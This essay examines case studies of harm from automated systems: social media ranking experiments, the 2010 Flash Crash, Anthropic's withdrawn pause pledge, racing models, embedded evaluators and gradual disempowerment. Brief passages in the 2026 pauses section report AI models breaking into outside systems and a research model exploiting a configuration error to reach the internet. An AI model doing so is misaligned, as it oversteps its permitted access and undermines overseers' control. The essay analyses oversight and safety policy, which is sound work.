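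Facebook adopted roughly that ratio in 2018. In January it announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on the effects, using internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The company's researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational and outraged because such posts now did better. According to the newspaper, Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce interaction. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

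The documents are good evidence that staff saw a side effect and told their managers, but weaker evidence of how it affected the public, since they don't measure how much anyone's opinions changed.

Social media companies have an incentive to rank by engagement because they sell advertising and earn more when people stay longer. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, and those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. If only one company gave up engagement ranking, it would risk losing that time to a rival.

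### Do people want what the feed selects?

Engagement is a proxy for what users value. Milli and colleagues tested how good a proxy it is in a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every post.

They reported the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary (0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium). The ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility between political camps (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Users liked the ranked posts very slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones (0.18). For politics, then, ranking by the proxy gave users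 less of what they said they wanted, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

The obvious remedy is a better measure. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the ten posts that the user said they most wanted to see, it became less angry and less hostile. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences serves the user better, but it still ignores how what they read affects everyone else. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

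### Does the feed change political attitudes?

Annoyance at a single post may fade within hours, so to find lasting effects researchers have to change people's feeds for days or months and question them afterwards. Most measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party, using a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Guess and colleagues ran their experiment on Facebook and Instagram for three months during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation. Garcia (2023) reviewed this work and three related papers in a commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, and concluded that they show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

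A smaller experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did find an effect. It was reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, later published in Science. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days in the summer of 2024. For the last seven days, a browser extension rearranged some participants' feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension moved these posts down for one group and added more of them for another.

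People who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term American trend. Both results are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 degrees, which is almost nothing, to 4.06.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It assigned 9,386 people either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from a range of reliable sources. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank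 by about 1.5 degrees, but the overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy between the parties or on support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching feeds did not affect polarisation, but users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Users who moved the other way did not become less conservative.

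The researchers think the explanation is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, some people chose to follow them, and the activists' posts would keep arriving after ranking was switched off. If so, an experiment that only switches ranking off will miss some of its influence. Another possible explanation is that the people who moved to the ranked feed had earlier gone out of their way to choose the chronological one, and may respond differently from other users.

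These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different things. Switching off Facebook's whole ranking system reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes may partly cancel out. Piccardi's and Stray's groups moved particular kinds of post, and Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to individual posts. Together the experiments are fair evidence that hostile posts can shift people's feelings by a degree or two, but they don't show that the platforms' own ranking has made Americans more hostile to each other.

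Milli's group found that ranking by engagement favoured hostile posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. This disagreement is harder to resolve than others. Neither result refutes the other, because the two groups defined hostility differently and collected their data more than a year apart.

The experiments also couldn't measure effects on the platform as a whole, because none of them changed the feed for everybody. If politicians write angrier posts because ranking rewards anger, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, and comparing two users of the same platform won't reveal the effect. Facebook's researchers were worried about this. The null results therefore don't show that ranking is harmless, but this limitation isn't evidence that the hidden effect is large. Stray and colleagues put the rise in American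 affective polarisation at about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so it began long before anyone had a ranked feed.

Their figures on time spent are some evidence against the momentum route, in which competition forces companies to keep a harmful system. The alternative rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. At least one company could apparently run a less divisive feed without people spending less time on it. The experiment covered only desktop computers, though, and most people read social media on their phones.

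### The Flash Crash

Trading programs caused a much faster accident. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studies every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, and quotes the report at length.

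At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". This rule is sensible in a calm market, where volume is a stand-in for how much the market can absorb, because the program sells slowly when few people are trading and faster when many are.

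The trouble is that the program's own sales add to the volume. Suppose everyone else trades *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Then

next minute's volume = *B* + 0.09 × *k* × this minute's volume

If *k* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*. Once *k* passes a threshold just over 11, as it does at 12, each minute's sales generate more volume than the previous minute's did, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell. Real markets are more complicated, but *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the same loop, in which selling raised volume and higher volume sped up the selling.

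The repeated resale came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold little at any time. As the price fell, they began selling contracts to one another. The official report calls this a "hot-potato" effect, in a passage that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The high volume made it look as if there were plenty of buyers, although very few people wanted to own the contracts.

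The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes, and the price fell by more than 5 per cent in the last four and a half minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours because it combined human traders with programs that took account of price and time.

This could happen without any of the fast traders' programs malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these firms' trades and price movements was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. The firms and the slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they would not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades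 ahead of others. Competition rewards that speed because slower firms are left offering out-of-date prices. A firm that waited to find out why the price was falling would probably have sold later and for less.

### Five seconds

By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where all E-mini trading takes place, stopped trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarted trading with an auction. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

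Slides that the SEC (2010) showed that month date the rebound from the pause. One case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because buyers might have come back anyway once the price was low enough. The fund's program, the original seller, kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The safeguard therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, without anyone having to find the program responsible and turn it off.

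The pause applied only to the E-mini. Individual shares and funds trade on many exchanges, and some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some people sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody expected to use. The exchanges could later cancel these trades, and did, only because a trade is an entry in a record.

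### Navinder Sarao and the claim that nobody meant harm

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He had used a program to place very large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice called spoofing. Other traders would see the orders, expect the price to fall and sell, and Sarao could profit from the drop. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served and a year's home confinement.

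The authorities said that his orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that afternoon, but the size of that contribution is disputed. He had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and his orders were much smaller than the fund's. His guilty plea established that he broke the law but did not settle whether he caused the crash.

Navinder Sarao's role makes it harder to cite the Flash Crash as a disaster without villains. He doesn't fit the definition of malice, since he wanted money and had nothing to gain from a market collapse as such. But he wasn't merely indifferent either, because his scheme depended on deceiving other traders and he profited from their losses, whereas the courier who blocked the fire exit had nothing to gain from a fire.

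The crash still partly supports the argument that harmless-looking mechanisms can cause harm. Neither the fund nor the high-frequency firms set out to crash the market, and their programs could amplify a fraudulent order just as well as an honest one. The possible role of fraud makes the crash a poor example of harm arising entirely from innocent optimisation. It is arguably more useful to people designing safeguards, though, because real systems will have to cope with people like Sarao.

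### What regulators changed, and why it is hard to copy

Within weeks, in June 2010, regulators began requiring a five-minute pause in trading any large company's shares that moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. They later replaced this with price bands that block trades too far from the recent average. They also banned the placeholder offers that had let shares sell for a penny, and tightened the rule for the whole stock market so that a 7 per cent fall in a day now stops trading for 15 minutes. This rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened each time.

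Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses interrupted trading in individual shares and funds. With some shares paused and others not, traders struggled to value funds that held both, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Regulators then revised the rules again.

This record is the strongest evidence in the two cases for relying on correction, and for making society resilient rather than trying to prevent every fault. But trading is unusually easy to correct. Prices are available immediately, and everyone accepts them as a sign of trouble. The exchange can stop every participant's trades, whether or not they agree. It also sets the trigger in advance, so nobody has to diagnose the fault first. This matters because diagnosis can be slow, and prosecutors took five years to charge Sarao.

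Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite the Flash Crash as a warning of a "flash war", in which automated defences respond to a false alarm and to each other faster than people can step in. They acknowledge that the market recovered quickly. Military systems would lack most of the market's safeguards, since two hostile armies have no exchange that could suspend them both for five seconds, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. The comparison is reasonable with respect to speed, but the crash gives no evidence about how likely governments are to hand such decisions to automated systems.

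A company can change its feed's ranking whenever it likes, as Facebook did in 2018, but the harm a feed does is harder to see than a sudden fall in prices. After years of experiments, researchers still disagree about how much harm ranking does, and the company earns money from leaving it alone. Gauthier and colleagues also raise the possibility that switching a feed back doesn't restore the views people held before. For those who doubt that people will correct AI systems in time, feeds are a stronger precedent than the Flash Crash, because they show how people can fail to correct a system even when it doesn't resist.

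Neither case tests what would happen if a system resisted human control. The fund's program had no way around the exchange's pause, and a ranking system doesn't try to stop engineers from changing its weights. The E-mini recovered in under half an hour. The effects of feeds may last longer, but seven weeks of changed opinions fall far short of people in a society permanently losing the ability to change their views.

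## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge: what competition does to safety commitments

The exchange in Chicago could stop every E-mini trader for five seconds. Nobody has that power over AI companies, so a company that wants to stop for safety reasons has to stop alone while its rivals carry on. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to do so if necessary. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because of what its rivals might do while it was stopped. The momentum route depends on competition leading companies to give up safeguards, and Anthropic gave one up and published its reasons.

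### The promise of 2023 and its replacement

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stricter safeguards. For example, if a model would make a catastrophic attack substantially easier, Anthropic had to protect it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. The company committed to "pause the scaling" or delay the release of stronger models if it became able to build them faster than it could provide the safeguards.

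Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning somewhat before the danger point, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic ruled out loosening the rules just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. It could imagine doing so only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and, as far as possible, explain its decision publicly. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, describes the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

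Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause pledge on 24 February 2026. It separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

A commitment to delay survives in an appendix, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It applies in two situations:

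- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors with such models have strong safety measures.** Anthropic will match them, and delay if it needs time to do so.

Neither commitment covers a careless rival close behind, which is the situation where competitive pressure is strongest.

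The new version requires more openness in return. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

### The company's reasons and the critics' reading

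Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post that accompanied the change. The first was that its tests seldom show clearly how much risk a model poses. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. The second reason was that governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. The third was that a single company might not be able to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

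This last reason is an odd one for dropping a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for exactly the situation in which Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs. A company without rivals could wait for them, at some cost to its investors, but waiting is much harder to justify when rivals won't wait. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

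Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that its decision to drop the pledge reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

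The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the dropped pledge as a broken promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

Anthropic can reply that it always said it would revise the policy, and that the policy achieved a lot. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost, and says it will maintain or improve them.

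Still, the timing fits the competitive explanation. Anthropic kept to the policy while it was easy to follow, and dropped the pause before it became a serious disadvantage. The effect on the company's behaviour is less clear, because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has since trained a model that the old policy would have stopped.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026) quotes him in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

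In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Stanciuc sees this as evidence of a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone.

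Coxon left before his shares vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. But his account is better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of any safeguard they removed. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about what it would do as competitive pressure grew.

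### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a trap as a race between several teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability, *c*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

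Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team has a lead of Δ over the next. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by going below *s* − Δ. It would get (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win, so it has a reason to overtake if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is therefore Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 over a completely hostile rival (*e* = 1), that level is 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If hostility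 falls by half, it rises to 0.6.

An extra team usually makes things worse because it narrows the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, the best team leads the second-best by a third of the range on average when there are two teams, and by a sixth when there are five.

The table applies the model to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. The chances of disaster are averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. The third row assumes that the leader is as careful as it can be without losing its lead.

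| Teams | Hostility, *e* | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Every team's capability | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | Every team's capability | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Every team's capability | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | Only its own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | No team's capability | 0% |

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the race can give a team more reason to cut safety. In the last row, where teams lack this knowledge, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. But a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its expected payoff falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. A team has more to gain from cutting safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is just behind.

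These results have exceptions. An extra team can reduce the danger if hostility is very low and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of several teams will probably be more capable and can take more care. The model also leaves out a lot, since its teams choose once, can't make agreements, and face no government. Even so, it describes one part of Anthropic's new policy well, because a company that promises to delay only while it has a significant lead is being as careful as its lead allows.

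### Two firms, with numbers

A smaller example shows when competition defeats caution and when it need not. The numbers are purely illustrative. Two equally good firms compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or cut safety. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts safety, it wins for certain. A winner that cut safety brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and each firm loses *L*. With *L* at 100, the payoffs are as follows, with Firm A's first:

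| | Firm B is careful | Firm B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 50, 50 | −10, 80 |
| **Firm A cuts safety** | 80, −10 | 35, 35 |

A firm that cuts safety alone has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, for an expected value of 80. The careful firm gets only its share of the risk, −10. If both cut safety, each can expect 45 from the prize and −10 from the risk, or 35 in total. If both are careful, each can expect 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by cutting safety whatever the other does (80 rather than 50, or 35 rather than −10), yet both would be better off if both were careful.

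Now suppose that a disaster would be much worse for the firms. A firm that cuts safety against a careful rival gets 90 − 0.1*L*, which is less than the 50 it would get by being careful once *L* is above 400. Above that point, a firm does best to be careful if its rival is. If its rival cuts safety, it still does better to cut too, because it can then gain half the prize. Its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival. At *L* = 500, a firm should be careful only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will be. At *L* = 1,000, 43 per cent is enough.

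If Coxon describes his former colleagues correctly, the people at Anthropic think they are in the second situation. They believe a disaster would be terrible and don't trust anyone else to prevent it. People at OpenAI who haven't absorbed the danger would be in the first. Better information about the risk could help in the first situation, but the second calls for evidence that rivals are being careful. Version 3.0 is a reasonable policy for a firm in the second situation, because it commits the firm to being careful if its rivals are. But it requires "strong evidence" about competitors, and if every company waits for such evidence before committing itself, none will commit first.

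### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did show some restraint in the second half of 2026. Both paused some of their tests after the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had broken into outside systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and Anthropic reported that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

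OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it halted training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

These pauses refute the simplest version of the claim, that no company in a race can stop, but they are weaker evidence against a more careful version. They were short and followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. Both companies held back during the summer, so neither had to let the other get ahead. Anthropic's 2023 promise was more demanding because it required the company to stop before anything had gone wrong and not resume until the safeguards were ready.

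Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. In late October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

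### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, the only one a company can carry out alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment.

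Anthropic started to carry it out in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish, though it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

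There are only six researchers. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Anthropic compared them to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but Krell notes that those inspectors work in whole teams and draw on decades of established practice.

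OpenAI did less than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four respected outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but points out that the groups get access to particular materials for particular questions, not the access of an employee. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

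Evaluators could supply the trust that competing firms lack. In the two-firm example with *L* at 500, a firm needs to be 82 per cent sure that its rival is being careful, and one of the few ways to become that sure is to have a credible outsider inside the rival's offices. Evidence that a rival is careful encourages care, but in Armstrong's model, knowing how far the rival has got makes the race more dangerous. Evaluators would therefore do most good by reporting fully on safety and saying little about progress.

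### An accord that nobody can enforce

Governments could solve the problem as the exchange did, with one rule for everybody, but the US government has chosen not to. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

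The accord is a single page. It asks each company for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. None of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* cites a report that found the accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

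After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies in the accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these deadlines had passed, so it was too early to say whether the companies would meet them. The White House statement did not mention a penalty for missing a deadline.

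The accord may still do some good. All six companies accepted the same duties, so none falls behind the others by carrying them out. Auditors might also help the companies trust each other. But a company that quietly did less than the others would save money and time, and nobody could punish it.

### Is the race a choice?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that competition forces anyone to race. They write mainly about states competing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match the best people at every mental task). For the sake of argument, they accept that AGI may come soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They then argue that a race would endanger even the leading state, which might lose control of its own rushed system or be attacked by a rival frightened that it would win. In the terms of the example,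 they argue that *L* is much larger than supporters of racing assume.

They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a state can use cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to influence its opponent. In a related complaint, Coxon warned against using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

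This is a good objection to the view that competition leaves companies no choice. Anthropic dropped its promise based on a prediction about its rivals, before the situation it feared had come about, and it could have waited. But a company that is free to choose still has to decide whether to trust its rivals. A firm at *L* = 500 that is only 60 per cent sure its rival will be careful does better by cutting safety, even if it knows that both would gain if both were careful.

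### Could liability and reputation reward care?

Companies that cause disasters may have to pay for them, and customers may avoid companies whose systems escape their control. John Strand, who owns a security firm, makes the second point in Global Security Mag's report, calling models going rogue "an actual business risk". If these pressures were strong enough, competition would favour careful companies.

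The example shows roughly how strong they would have to be. If *L* = 100 and a winner that had cut safety must also pay damages after a disaster, those damages must exceed 300 to stop a firm from cutting safety against a careful rival, and 900, or nine times the prize, if the rival is cutting too. Few firms could pay that much, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt anyway has no reason to fear a larger bill. A fine for cutting safety, charged whether or not a disaster follows, works much better. Any fine above 45 is enough in both cases, provided that firms are certain to be caught. This requires inspectors and somebody with the power to impose the fine, but the accord provides only the inspectors.

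Reputation best encourages safety when outsiders can see how careful a company is. When they can't, the company may gain more from looking good than from being safe. Fear of looking bad beside competitors was one reason Uber engineers switched off the emergency brake.

### Does pausing alone help?

That leaves Anthropic's main argument, that a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. The example supports this, but only because it assumes that the winner's carelessness is the only source of danger. If the rival is going to cut safety anyway, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent whether or not the other firm does the same, so a firm that holds back loses its share of the prize without making anyone safer.

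The conclusion changes if every careless developer adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent when one firm cuts safety and 15 per cent when both do. A firm now gains by matching a careless rival only if *L* is below 850. Above that, it does better to stay careful even if it is certain to lose the race. The assumption of added danger seems closer to what happened in July, since most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A system can do damage during testing, long before any firm has won the race.

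A leading company may also influence its rivals, as Anthropic did when OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied its first policy. That is a reason for careful companies to keep competing. But Anthropic's rivals copied a framework built around a promise to pause, so the example also shows that a company can lead others towards caution by committing itself first.

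## Gradual disempowerment: losing control by delegating it

Competition, which gave Anthropic a reason to drop a safeguard, also gives ordinary companies, ministries and armies a reason to hand work to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that enough of these decisions could leave people permanently unable to influence the economy, their culture or the state, even if the AI does the work well and follows every instruction. This would require neither a rebellion by an AI system nor a sudden jump in capability.

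### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and governments give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but in the researchers' view it is mostly because economies and governments depend on people's work. A coffee grower and a shipping firm serve a customer they have never met because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools.

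Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. AI may eventually do the rest too, including deciding which calculations are worth doing. A firm that keeps people checking every decision would then be slower than a rival that doesn't. Software is also cheap to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and employers pay social security contributions for people but not for programs. Expecting automation adds to the pressure to automate, because a student who thinks AI will soon do the accounts has less reason to become an accountant, which leaves firms with fewer accountants to hire.

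### From automated work to a government that can ignore its citizens

The link between work and political influence is the clearest part of the argument, and an invented economy can illustrate it. Only the workers' starting share of income is realistic, since workers in the United States have received around 60 per cent of income for over a century.

1. The economy produces 100. Workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. The government taxes all income at 30 per cent, so it collects 18 from wages and 12 from profits.
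2. A school programme that costs 5 and raises wages by a third brings in 6 in extra tax, so it pays for itself. A general strike would stop most production and most of the government's revenue.
3. Firms replace most of their workers with AI. Output triples to 300, but wages fall to 30 while profits rise to 270.
4. The government now collects 9 from wages and 81 from profits. The same school programme would bring in only 3, less than it costs, and a general strike would threaten only a tenth of revenue.
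5. People who have lost their wages live on government payments. The government no longer depends on them for money, but they depend on the government.

This government is three times richer than before and could easily afford the schools. Voters might insist on them. The example shows only that the government would no longer lose money by refusing.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxes. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers can spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't settle what a democracy would do with a sudden fortune. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can apparently survive a change in the state's source of income.

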